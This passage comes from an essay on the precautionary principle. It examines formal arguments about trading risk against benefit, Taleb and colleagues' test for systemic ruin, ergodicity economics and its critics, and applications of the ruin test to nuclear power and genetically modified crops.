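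This objection is much weaker than a charge of logical contradiction. Stefánsson concedes that most people wouldn't call the problem an inconsistency, and in later work he notes that other decision rules have similar trouble when many small harms add up. Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, also challenges the scope of these results, using arguments from judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can consistently combine its members' opinions on related questions. The conflict between parts and whole is a practical defect that a regulator can sometimes manage, but a government that ranks one dam both above and equal to another has no ranking to act on.

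### Incomplete likelihoods and incommensurable values

Peterson suggested that his theorem could be extended to outcomes that can't be compared. Boyer-Kassem doubted this because the Archimedean and ranking conditions would both need reformulating. Stewart (2024) carries out the extension in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

Stewart no longer requires a person to rank acts, only to say which options in any given set are acceptable. If she finds careers in medicine and music both acceptable, she may think them equally good, or she may be unable to compare them. Stewart also allows some likelihoods to be incomparable, so a person may be unable to say whether a drought is more likely than a flood.

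His precautionary condition applies to two acts that each have one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is a more acceptable choice than the other and neither has a negligible probability. If one act is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, it isn't acceptable when the other is available. His replacement for the Archimedean condition requires at least one exception, in which two acts have the same possible outcomes, only one of those outcomes is catastrophic, and the act that is sufficiently more likely to lead to it is still acceptable.

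The trade-off condition makes the riskier act in that pair acceptable, but the precautionary condition rules it out. If the high dam is ever an acceptable choice over the low dam, a government that accepts the precautionary condition contradicts itself. Stewart's two-line proof doesn't assume dominance or a complete and transitive ranking.

He also generalizes Peterson's simpler theorem, which uses a cruder precautionary condition under which two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Two dams with the same 1% risk of bursting would have to count as equal even if one of them made a good harvest far more likely. This contradicts the ordinary requirement that, other things being equal, an act is better the less likely it is to lead to a bad outcome. Stewart acknowledges that an advocate of precaution can drop the part of the condition about equal risks.

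Stewart's stronger result shows that incomparable values and incomplete likelihoods don't by themselves make precaution compatible with trade-offs. To answer Peterson, a defender has to claim that the riskier of two acts is never acceptable, whatever the benefit. Pointing out that lives and money have no common measure isn't enough, because someone who can't compare two acts may still find the riskier one acceptable.

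The result doesn't show that it is irrational to hold the precautionary condition without exceptions. Stewart weakened the trade-off condition so far that it amounts to a single exception to the precautionary condition, so it obviously contradicts a precautionary condition that allows none. His theorem also confirms Boyer-Kassem's suspicion that precaution conflicts directly with trade-offs, even without the other conditions. It doesn't cover cases in which nobody can specify any relevant outcomes, though Stewart doubts that the principle has an interesting use there.

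He suggests that precaution and trade-offs can coexist if people apply them one after the other. A government choosing between dams would first keep only those that have the highest expected value on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities, then use caution to choose among them. If the estimates all favored the same dam, the government would choose it even if another seemed safer.

### Dropping the Archimedean condition

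Paul Bartha and C. T. DesRoches published a model in 2021 that gives precaution priority, and Steel and Bartha developed it further in 2023. Stefánsson explains how the model works in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

In the model, every outcome has two scores. The first is −1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker calculates the expected value of both scores for each act and chooses the act with the highest expected catastrophe score. She uses the ordinary score only to break ties. This rule is called lexical priority because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

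An act's expected catastrophe score is minus its probability of catastrophe. The low dam therefore scores −0.01, the middle dam −0.02 and the high dam −0.03, so the government chooses the low dam. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies the precautionary condition. The contradiction disappears because the government never treats a better harvest as making up for an extra percentage point of risk.

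The model satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, which requires that any outcome, however bad, be worth risking for something better if its probability is low enough. Continuity is close to the Archimedean condition, the assumption in dispute, so the model drops little else. The model's existence also means that Peterson's result can't show that every precautionary decision rule contradicts itself.

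Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly as a practical tool. When the probabilities and values are too uncertain for an expected-value calculation, the model gives a clear answer, and that answer may be good enough even if some benefit would in principle justify some risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson accepts that people using the model might often do better than people attempting a full cost-benefit analysis, but he objects to the line between catastrophic and other outcomes.

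Suppose a government in a pandemic decides that 10,000 patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the government thinks the economic gain from staying open is worth that. Then the least trusted expert says there could be 10,000. If the government gives him any credence at all, no economic gain can now justify staying open, even though his estimate is only one patient higher.

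The government could make the line vague, so that no single patient matters so much. Stefánsson argues that it would then either permit circular choices, in which it prefers one policy to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, or have no permissible option. Circular choices would bring back the incoherence that the model was supposed to remove, and having no permissible option would bring back Sunstein's paralysis.

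### What a restriction to ruin changes

Taleb and colleagues restrict the principle to ruin, but Peterson's theorem still applies because it was about fatal outcomes from the start. Every step of the proof still holds if the cut-off for a fatal outcome is moved from a flooded town to human extinction. For example, the same contradiction follows if the dams are replaced with three policies that carry extinction risks of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, and each increase in risk brings benefits that seem to make up for it.

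The restriction does make it more reasonable to give up the Archimedean condition. Giving it up for ordinary fatal outcomes is absurd, because a clinical trial may kill a volunteer, and a society that accepted no increase in that risk for any benefit would have no new drugs. Refusing to trade extinction for ordinary goods is not absurd in the same way, because a society that refuses this trade can still run clinical trials, build dams and reopen after a lockdown.

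The lexical model also fits extinction better than it fits a threshold number of patients. Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that there may be a difference in kind between humanity dying out and humanity almost dying out. If so, the government doesn't have to explain why 10,000 is so much worse than 9,999. But he also notes that the difference would be one of degree if extinction is bad because of all the people who would then never live. The permanent collapse of civilization, which the restricted principle also covers, is harder to separate from lesser disasters, since it can leave more or fewer survivors with more or less technology.

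Even if the line is sharp, the badness of extinction doesn't rule out accepting some risk of it for a large enough benefit. Suppose extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, ignoring future generations. A one-in-8-billion risk of it then has an expected loss of one death, and a policy that carries the risk but is certain to save two people is worth adopting. Counting future generations would raise the number of people the policy must save, perhaps enormously, but the number would still be finite. A defender who rejects the Archimedean condition has to hold that no number would be enough. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously, and he observes that most people don't act on it. They support research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings that it could cause a catastrophe or even extinction, because they expect safer roads and more accurate medical diagnoses. They may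 simply not believe the warnings, but someone who does believe them and still supports the research has accepted a trade-off.

Strict lexical priority also means that the slightest reduction in the risk of ruin outweighs every other benefit. A defender who finds this too extreme might say that no benefit justifies a serious increase in the risk, but that small increases don't matter. This brings back the contradiction, because if the government may accept an extra 1 in 100,000 risk for a large enough benefit, it may do so 300 times. Together these steps would raise the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, an increase the government would have refused as a single step.

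A ceiling on the total risk of ruin would avoid both problems. The government could weigh costs and benefits below the ceiling but refuse to exceed it for any benefit. It would need to add up the risks from all dangerous activities, because 20 activities that each carry a 0.1% risk together carry a risk of nearly 2%. Such a list would be endless for farm chemicals but might be manageable for ruin, since far fewer activities could plausibly end civilization. Somebody would still have to estimate each risk and decide which activities to allow under the ceiling.

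## Telling a risk of ruin from an ordinary risk

A ceiling on the total risk of ruin can work only if people can tell which activities count towards it. Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin. If there is reason to suspect that an activity carries such a risk, they argue, nobody should go ahead until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and its proponents have to supply the proof. Precaution can still make sense for lesser risks, as it did for cigarettes long before the evidence against them was conclusive, but other considerations can outweigh it in those cases.

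### Ruin as an absorbing barrier

The idea of ruin comes from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who has lost all his money and can't borrow has to stop playing, so he has no chance to win it back. He has hit an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can't leave once it enters. Extinction is an absorbing barrier for a species, but a recession, however deep, isn't one for a national economy, because output can grow again.

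An absorbing barrier makes a loss larger because it also rules out later gains. Suppose a firm expects to earn $10 million a year for 30 years, and can make an extra $12 million now by accepting a 5% risk of bankruptcy. Bankruptcy would wipe out all 30 years of profit, so the expected loss is 5% of $300 million, or $15 million, and the firm should decline. A manager who counted only one year's lost profit would put the expected loss at $0.5 million and accept. This is still an ordinary expected-value calculation. Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as an infinite loss, but their way of classifying risks doesn't depend on that.

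Whether a barrier is absorbing depends on which system is at stake. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, imagines a gambler who has an edge over a casino and plans to give his winnings to charity, but has only the cash in his pocket. Running out is an absorbing barrier because he has to stop gambling for the evening, yet there seems to be no reason to analyze his choice differently from that of a gambler with a credit card. Taleb and colleagues can accept this, because they leave personal bets to personal preference and reserve precaution for society as a whole. A broke gambler can find a job, and a flooded town can get help from the rest of the country, but nobody outside humanity could rebuild humanity.

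### Local harm, systemic harm and fat tails

Systemic harm spreads through connected parts of a system, while local harm stays where it began. Taleb and colleagues think that scientists can often study these connections to tell which kind of harm a hazard would cause, even if they can't predict the harm itself. Forest fires are among the largest spreading events in nature, but oceans, deserts and rivers stop them. Ships and aircraft have carried diseases and invasive species past such barriers. Financial firms became more dependent on one another in the late 20th century, and statistics from the calm years before 2008 didn't show how far a failure could spread.

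Taleb and colleagues also look at the tail of the probability distribution, which describes how likely extreme events are. Human weight has a thin tail, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but wealth has a fat tail, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. When a harm has a fat tail, the largest single event can account for most of the total. Heart attacks have a thin tail, so the total comes from many events, and no single day could account for 99% of a year's cases.

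The formal definition uses two independent losses, *X*₁ and *X*₂, drawn from the same distribution. The tail is fat if, as *x* grows, the probability that their sum exceeds *x* approaches twice the probability that a single loss exceeds *x*. So when the total is enormous, one loss almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. With a bell curve, an enormous total more likely comes from two fairly large losses.

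Extreme events become rare much faster on a bell curve than in a distribution with a fat tail. On a bell curve, an event six standard deviations above the average is about 1.4 million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, an event twice as large is only four times rarer. When losses have a fat tail, a long record of small ones is therefore weak evidence that no big one is coming. Connections tend to fatten the tail because shocks that spread can set off others, whereas independent shocks largely cancel out.

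Combining the two distinctions gives Taleb and colleagues a table with four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, but with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

The table is useful for a first sorting, but on its own it counts too many risks as ruin. The 2008 financial crisis was systemic, and Taleb and colleagues give financial crises as an example of fat tails. But it wasn't ruin, because economies recovered. Irreversibility, the condition that excludes it, is in their text but not in the table.

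The table may also cover too little. Chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer through countless small releases, which accumulated because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. A regulator looking for one enormous release would have found none. This case contradicts Taleb and colleagues' argument that small impacts don't accumulate in anything that lasts. The argument does hold for a coffee cup, which survives millions of faint earthquakes but would break in one strong one.

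The evidence standard is the weakest part of the scheme. Taleb and colleagues say the essential question is whether global harm is possible, but a standard of bare possibility would bring back the paralysis objection. They do exclude some fanciful cases, such as scratching one's nose and setting off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because the planet has survived trillions of small disturbances. In practice, they look for a way the harm could spread and for the lack of a long safe record, which is a more reasonable standard. But the planet's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived.

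### The objection about crossing the road

Critics often say that nothing is totally safe, and that anyone who took precaution seriously would never cross a road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people don't cross blindfolded, but this is a point about ordinary risk management and doesn't explain why ruin is different. More importantly, they add that one pedestrian's mistake doesn't make others step in front of cars. They call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking one's own life with risking civilization.

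In a made-up example, each of the world's 8 billion people crosses a road twice a day, with a one-in-10-million chance of dying each time. Each person's annual risk is 0.0073%, and about 584,000 people die in a year. If the accidents are independent, the annual total will rarely differ from that figure by more than 2,000. Now suppose a technology has a 0.0073% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people at once. Its expected toll in the first year is also 584,000, but it will almost certainly kill nobody that year, and if the risk persists, it will eventually kill everyone. Anyone who looked only at expected deaths for the year would treat the two hazards as equal.

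This answers the complaint that precaution would keep people at home, but not Sunstein's objection when a precaution itself carries a risk of ruin.

### When doubt about a model calls for more caution

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubt about climate models is a reason for governments to do more about climate change, though people who distrust the models often conclude that governments should do less. If a model predicts moderate harm and may be wrong, the outcome could be better or worse than predicted, and the chance of a better outcome doesn't help people survive a worse one.

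The size of this effect depends on the tail of the probability distribution. Suppose a loss of 10 units means ruin, and the probability of a loss larger than *x* is (*s*/*x*)², where *s* measures how uncertain people are. If *s* is 1, the probability of ruin is 1%. Doubling *s* raises it to 4%. With a bell curve centered 10 units away from ruin, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability by more than 10,000 trillion, but the result is still only about 1 in 3.5 million.

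The argument works only when the model's central forecast is survival. If the central forecast is ruin, doubting the model raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose the center of a bell curve lies two standard deviations beyond the point of ruin, so that the probability of ruin is 98%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers that probability to 84%. The argument therefore can't show that doubt about a forecast of catastrophe is itself a reason for precaution.

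The effects of the precaution may also be uncertain. Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has a longer track record, so leaving things as they are involves less uncertainty. That is a fair point when the alternative to a new technology is an old practice, but not when the alternative is also new.

### How small risks add up

Taleb and colleagues make their strongest claim about repeated risks. If someone accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off and survives, the same reasons seem to justify accepting the next one, and so on until one of them brings ruin. They conclude that people must consider any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

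The calculation behind this is short. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*. If the exposures are independent, the probability of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Exposures | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
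| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,050 | 99% |

Adding the risks would give 100% after 10,000 exposures. That is too high, because a world ruined at the 3,000th exposure can't be ruined again at the 7,000th. But as long as *p* stays the same and the exposures continue, the probability of ruin approaches 100%.

The exposures may not continue, though. A society that accepts ten such risks and then stops has a total risk of about 0.1%, and accepting one risk does not commit it to accepting the rest. A commenter on the forum post about ergodicity gives the example of a bet with a 99% chance of multiplying one's money by 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing it all. A person might sensibly take it once or twice and then stop.

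The exposures may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new chemical destroys something essential to life the first time anyone uses it, and otherwise it is harmless. Using it 10,000 times is no more dangerous than using it once. The formula would put the risk at 63%, because it treats one unknown fact about the chemical as 10,000 independent risks.

Ruin isn't certain, even if independent exposures go on forever, as long as the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in every period after that. The chance of surviving the first four periods is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875, or about 82%. Later periods reduce it only slightly, so the chance of never being ruined is about 81%. In general, if the risks are independent and none is certain to bring ruin, permanent survival is possible whenever their sum is finite. Here the sum is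 20% (10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on), and the probability of ruin can't be larger than that.

If the risk declines too slowly, ruin is still certain eventually. For example, if the risk in each period is 10% divided by the period's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the sum of the risks grows without limit. The probability of ruin reaches 50% after about 530 periods, but it takes roughly 5 billion to reach 90%.

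Gambling shows how a risk can fall by itself. Someone who starts with $10 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, against a bank with unlimited money, will eventually go broke. If he wins 51% of the time instead, he has a 33% chance of never going broke, and starting with $100 raises that chance to 98%. As his winnings grow, it takes a longer losing streak to ruin him. Insurers rely on the same effect when they charge more in premiums than they expect to pay in claims.

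Anyone who argues that a possible ruin is inevitable therefore needs to say how many exposures there will be, whether they are independent, and why the risk won't fall quickly. For humanity these are open questions. People may learn to handle dangerous technologies more safely, or they may keep inventing more dangerous ones. A permanent ceiling on the total risk would keep the sum of the risks finite, but only if it covered all future risks together and not just those of one year.

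### Ole Peters's gamble

Another argument against accepting risks of ruin draws on ergodicity economics, a research program started by the physicist Ole Peters. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) explain it with a game in which a player's wealth rises by 50% when a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% when it lands tails.

Suppose each player starts with $100, and each toss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 on heads or 0.6 on tails. After two tosses, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a toss, but three out of four players have lost money. One head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about $13,150 because a few players make enormous fortunes, but the typical player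 has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Peters and Adamou call a process ergodic if its expected value equals the average over one long run. This game is non-ergodic because the two differ. They recommend choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time, which here means refusing to play.

The game is non-ergodic, but it has no absorbing barrier. A player who is down to 52 cents can get back to $100 with 13 heads in a row. So showing that a hazard is non-ergodic doesn't show that it is ruinous. Investments that grow or shrink by percentages are commonly non-ergodic too. If non-ergodicity were the test, the restricted principle would cover pension funds, which few people would want.

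The forum post describes a game that does have a barrier. Each round has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Expected happiness grows by 80% a round, but in a simulation of 500 worlds, the last one ended in round 59. This game is also non-ergodic, but it is ruinous because a world that has ended can't play another round.

### What economists say

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) claims that expected values are meaningful only if there are many parallel cases to average over or the process is ergodic. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that this misunderstands expected utility theory. The theory assigns a utility to each outcome, weights it by its probability and recommends the option with the highest total. It can guide one person's single choice without requiring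 that anyone receive the average.

The theory doesn't recommend Peters's game to everyone, either. Collins points out in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that economists already explain the refusal by risk aversion. If utility is the square root of wealth, $100 has a utility of 10. One toss gives an even chance of $150 or $60, which has an average utility of 9.997, so even this mildly risk-averse person would narrowly refuse. Repetition doesn't create a problem, because someone considering two tosses can treat them as a single bet with outcomes of $225, $90 and $36.

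Doctor and colleagues also attack the growth rule itself. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. In each round of process B, wealth has a 99.99% chance of growing tenfold and a 0.01% chance of being divided by 10 to the power of 200,000. B has a better than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million. But B's rare collapse is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate, so someone following the rule would choose A, while almost everyone would choose B.

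That example also weakens the case for an absolute rule against ruin. B's bad outcome is effectively ruin, and following the growth rule means accepting certain poverty to avoid a 0.03% chance of that outcome. Like lexical priority, the growth rule lets a very small chance of disaster outweigh everything else.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the program has few testable implications and adds little to work on growth rates from the 1950s. He compares its growth rule with expected utility theory for an investor who splits her money between a risky fund and a safe one. Under the growth rule, she puts a share (*μ* − *r*)/*σ*² in the risky fund, where *μ* is its expected return, *r* the safe return and *σ* the volatility. Under expected utility theory, with the most common type of utility function, she divides that share by *γ*, a measure of her risk aversion.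 The two agree when *γ* is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the risky fund is expected to return 4 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule puts all her money in it, whatever her risk aversion. Under expected utility theory, an investor with a *γ* of 4 puts in only 25%.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, likewise see the program as traditional growth maximization with a new justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters (2023), replied that their criticism rests on a misunderstanding and that experiments can distinguish between the theories. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, maintain that nobody has answered their criticism.

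The experiments have improved since Toda wrote. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues found that people became more risk-averse when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to or subtracted from it. The study had only 18 participants. Doctor and colleagues also objected that the experimenters paid for just 10 of 312 rounds, chosen at random, which made it hard for participants to work out what their choices were worth.

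Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with 58 participants, this time with Peters on the team. Participants could see their wealth change after every choice, and their pay depended on the final amount. The growth theory predicts a risk-aversion score of 0 when gambles add to or subtract from wealth and 1 when they multiply it, whereas a person with a fixed attitude to risk would have the same score in both settings. The results favored the growth theory strongly enough to pass a threshold the researchers had set in advance. This weakens Toda's complaint about testability, but how people gamble for a few hundred dollars isn't evidence of how a society ought to treat extinction.

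None of these objections changes the arithmetic of the gamble. Humanity has only one run, and the average over many possible worlds can be excellent even when most of them end badly. But this doesn't prove that anyone should refuse such a gamble, because refusing requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and that judgment doesn't follow from ergodicity. Another commenter on the forum post points out that risk-neutral people should welcome games like the one that doubles happiness or ends the world, because the few surviving worlds are good enough to outweigh the rest.

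### A checklist for classifying a hazard

Someone judging a precautionary argument can ask these questions about the hazard:

1. What could be lost, and could anyone or anything restore it? If recovery is possible, even after decades, the risk is an ordinary one.
2. How would the harm spread from where it began, and what might stop it?
3. Could one event do most of the damage, or could small harms build up past the point of recovery? Either is enough for ruin.
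4. What evidence is there that the harm could really reach that scale? A story about how it might happen is not enough.
5. How often will people face the risk, are the exposures independent, and is the risk falling?

The first four questions determine whether a hazard is a risk of ruin, and the fifth helps estimate how large the risk is over time. The 2008 financial crisis fails the first question because economies recovered, and road accidents fail the second because they don't spread. A large enough asteroid passes all four. It could destroy humanity, its dust would spread through the atmosphere, one impact would be enough, and the fossil record contains mass extinctions that scientists link to impacts.

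A commenter on the forum post worries that if ruin is a special category, people must either drop everything to prevent asteroid strikes or admit that they have no way to make decisions while one is possible. But the fifth question still matters. If a ruinous impact happens once in 100 million years (a round figure for illustration), the risk over a century is about one in a million. The restricted principle also has no activity to ban, since nobody is causing the asteroid. A government can decide what to spend on telescopes by comparing that risk with others.

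## The ruin test applied to genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues applied their ruin test to two disputed technologies. They concluded that the precautionary principle applies to genetically modified crops, but that nuclear power, in small amounts, can be left to cost-benefit analysis. They disclose that the main association of American nuclear operators paid Taleb for lectures on risk in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The payment is a reason to check the argument about nuclear power closely, though it doesn't make the verdict on nuclear power wrong.

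### Nuclear power as a local risk

Taleb and colleagues accept that a meltdown or a waste leak can do great damage. But they leave nuclear power outside the principle because scientists have studied these hazards extensively and the damage from a local plant is far from global. Fallout thins out as it travels and can't reproduce. Since the worst case has a limit, officials can estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then weigh that against the benefits of the electricity. That calculation should include the deaths that followed Japan's reactor shutdown.

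This verdict covers only small quantities of nuclear power. Taleb and colleagues write that with large quantities, people should worry about "an unseen risk" and invoke the precautionary principle. They want analysts to work out how much nuclear power can be used while keeping the threats local. They also worry about waste, some of which remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years.

They don't explain how more reactors would turn a local risk into a global one. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year (an invented figure). Ten reactors would have an accident about once in 1,000 years, and 1,000 reactors about once in ten years. If the accidents are independent, the larger fleet causes more local disasters but no global one. The reservation about quantity could be right, but only if something linked the reactors, such as a shared design fault, or if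 the harm built up over time, as it might with leaking waste.

### Genetically modified crops as a systemic risk

According to the project's website, *The Precautionary Principle*, the argument is about transgenic organisms, which carry genes that engineers have transferred into them, often from another species. Transgenic plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the new genes from the old, so Taleb and colleagues begin by arguing that the risk can't be kept in one place.

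People are widely exposed too. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified, and processed foods contain a lot of corn as syrup, oil and starch. Taleb and colleagues add that companies don't test these foods on people before selling them.

The next step is monoculture, which means growing a single crop over a large area. If the plants share a weakness, one disease can destroy them together, as happened in the 19th-century potato famine.

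The last step compares traditional breeding with genetic engineering. In traditional breeding, farmers change plants gradually and locally, so a harmful variant tends to die out before it spreads far. Taleb and colleagues call this bottom-up and expect it to produce thin tails. Genetic engineers work top-down. They make a change that no long history of selection has tested, and growers then plant the modified crop across whole regions. Similarly, a pathogen that has become fairly mild in its usual animal host may be deadly when it jumps to people.

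On this argument, the crops fall in the one quadrant where precaution applies, because their potential harm is systemic, fat-tailed and irreversible. But most of its steps show only that exposure is wide, not that harm would be. If wide exposure were enough, vaccines would fail the test too, since most of the world's children receive them, yet Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination on the ground that it carries no systemic risk.

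They also say little about what the ruin would consist of. Rupert Read, a co-author of the paper, is more specific in an excerpt from *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* on his website. He names the collapse of enormous uniform monocultures and a connected collapse of biodiversity.

### What biologists object to

Wayne Parrott, a crop scientist at the University of Georgia, tries to spell out on the Parrott Lab website how genetically modified crops could lead to ruin. In his reconstruction, genes from a modified crop move into other crops and make them so desirable that farmers everywhere plant the same thing. A new disease then wipes it out, and humanity starves.

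He thinks this scenario ignores basic biology. Nobody knows of a way for genes to move between crops on the necessary scale. No single plant species grows everywhere, and neither does any crop variety, because breeders have to adapt each variety to local temperatures, day lengths and soils. Adapting a variety takes far more genes than anyone has ever seen move. Most plant diseases are also confined to particular conditions, and farmers can hold off an epidemic with chemicals until breeders produce a resistant variety. Finally, if a modified plant could bring about this scenario, a conventional one could too.

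The point about local conditions is a good answer to the fear that one variety will cover the world, but a weaker answer to the fear that one trait will. Breeders can put the same gene into many varieties, each suited to its own region. If that gene carried a hidden weakness, all of those varieties might fail in the same few years. This seems to be the best version of the monoculture argument, and Parrott doesn't address it. Even so, it describes a terrible shortage more than ruin. Other crops would survive, and farmers could replant with seed that lacked the gene. For civilization to collapse permanently, the failure would have to reach most staple crops before anyone could respond.

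Parrott's last objection does more damage, because it concerns the classification itself:

| | Nuclear power in small amounts | Genetically modified crops | Conventional crops in monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reproduce and spread? | No | Yes, by seed and pollen | Yes, by seed and pollen |
| Could many sites fail together? | Only if they share a fault | Yes, if they share a weakness | Yes, as the potatoes did |
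| Where do new traits come from? | Not applicable | Engineers insert genes | Breeders select plants over generations |

Modified crops differ from conventional ones only in the bottom row. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary monoculture is dangerous, but they think the long evolutionary history of traditional crops offers some assurance. The classification therefore depends on whether inserting a gene makes disaster much more likely than breeding does.

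The history of natural organisms is less reassuring than Taleb's precautionary principle paper suggests. The potatoes in the Irish famine were a product of traditional breeding. Alan Forrester points out in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, that the Black Death evolved naturally and killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. Neither case was ruin for humanity, so they don't refute the claim that the worst natural accidents stay below a global scale, but they show that a harmful variant doesn't always die out locally.

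Modified crops also differ from one another. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman contrasts the Flavr Savr tomato, whose makers used DNA that the tomato already contained, with a tomato that has a fish gene. Anyone writing a rule for all modified crops has to treat both tomatoes the same way or use biology to explain which differences matter.

### Whether a risk specialist needs biology

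When critics ask whether they are biologists, Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. They call the demand for biological credentials the carpenter fallacy, and they used the term again when a biologist, Trevor Charles, asked them for citations. Gelman liked the line and is generally sympathetic to treating correlated risks differently from individual ones, but he said he felt "unmoored" in the dispute over crops.

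Some readers who replied to him saw the problem with the comparison. Probability theory can predict what a fair wheel will do, but someone has to find out whether the wheel is fair. An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so a gambler who keeps betting on red is almost certain to go broke eventually. By the same mathematics, he might never go broke if a fault in the wheel raised the chance of red above one half.

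A statistician could detect a fault in a roulette wheel by recording thousands of spins, without knowing how the wheel was built. That doesn't work for ruin, as Taleb and colleagues themselves insist, because the evidence would arrive too late. So people who understand how the hazard works matter more in these cases. Probability theory can show what follows if a hazard is systemic, but biologists have to determine whether a gene can move from corn into other plants and what it would do there.

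Risk specialists can add an allowance for the chance that biologists have misunderstood something basic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global famine requires a shared trait to enter most staple crops, a disease to exploit it, the disease to reach nearly every growing region, and nobody to find a substitute in time. If each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the probability of famine is 1 in 100 million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the biologists are wrong about something basic, and a 1% chance of famine if they are, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that risk comes from doubt about the biology, which a biologist who trusted the first calculation would have left out.

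Taleb and colleagues are right to be suspicious of expert confidence, and they list drugs, including thalidomide and Vioxx, that passed their tests and then harmed people. But doubt about plant biology applies to new conventional varieties as well as genetically modified ones. It can raise the estimated risk of both without showing that genetically modified crops belong in a different class.

### What a clean record shows

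The published evidence since 2014 seems reassuring. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health, told a workshop for Philippine judges that global data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects from approved crops. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and ran the workshop with an industry group, so this isn't a neutral summary. A commenter on Gelman's post quotes a research review by Klümper and Qaim, which found that adopting the crops had on average reduced chemical pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%.

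Taleb and colleagues would say that this settles little. They compare it to playing Russian roulette with a gun that has a great many chambers and calling the game safe because the last player survived. They likewise dismiss the argument that potatoes and tomatoes came to Europe from the Americas without causing an environmental disaster, because a few safe introductions can't show that the next one will be safe.

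The safety record of genetically modified crops is too short to rule out a small annual risk of ruin on its own. Farmers have grown these crops commercially for about 30 years. If the annual risk is constant and the years are independent, 30 years without ruin rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 9.5% a year. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years.

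But a catastrophe usually has earlier stages that people can look for. If genes spreading into other crops could lead to famine, biologists can measure how far the genes have spread. If the food is poisonous, some of the people who eat it should fall ill long before everybody does. Thirty years without these signs is much better evidence of safety than 30 years without a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against a harm that stays hidden until it strikes everywhere at once, but anyone who proposes such a harm has to explain what it would be.

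In their replies to critics, Taleb and colleagues mostly discuss harms smaller than ruin. According to another commenter on Gelman's post, they answered Klümper and Qaim by pointing to weeds that have evolved resistance to herbicides, and argued that people may eat more pesticide even if farmers spray less, since some corn now makes its own pesticide. These may be real problems, but a different commenter asks what the amount of pesticide in food has to do with ruin. A regulator can weigh such harms against higher yields in the ordinary way.

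### Golden rice and the cost of a wrong classification

Golden rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene in its grains, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to World Health Organization data cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, a lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them, up to 250,000, die within 12 months.

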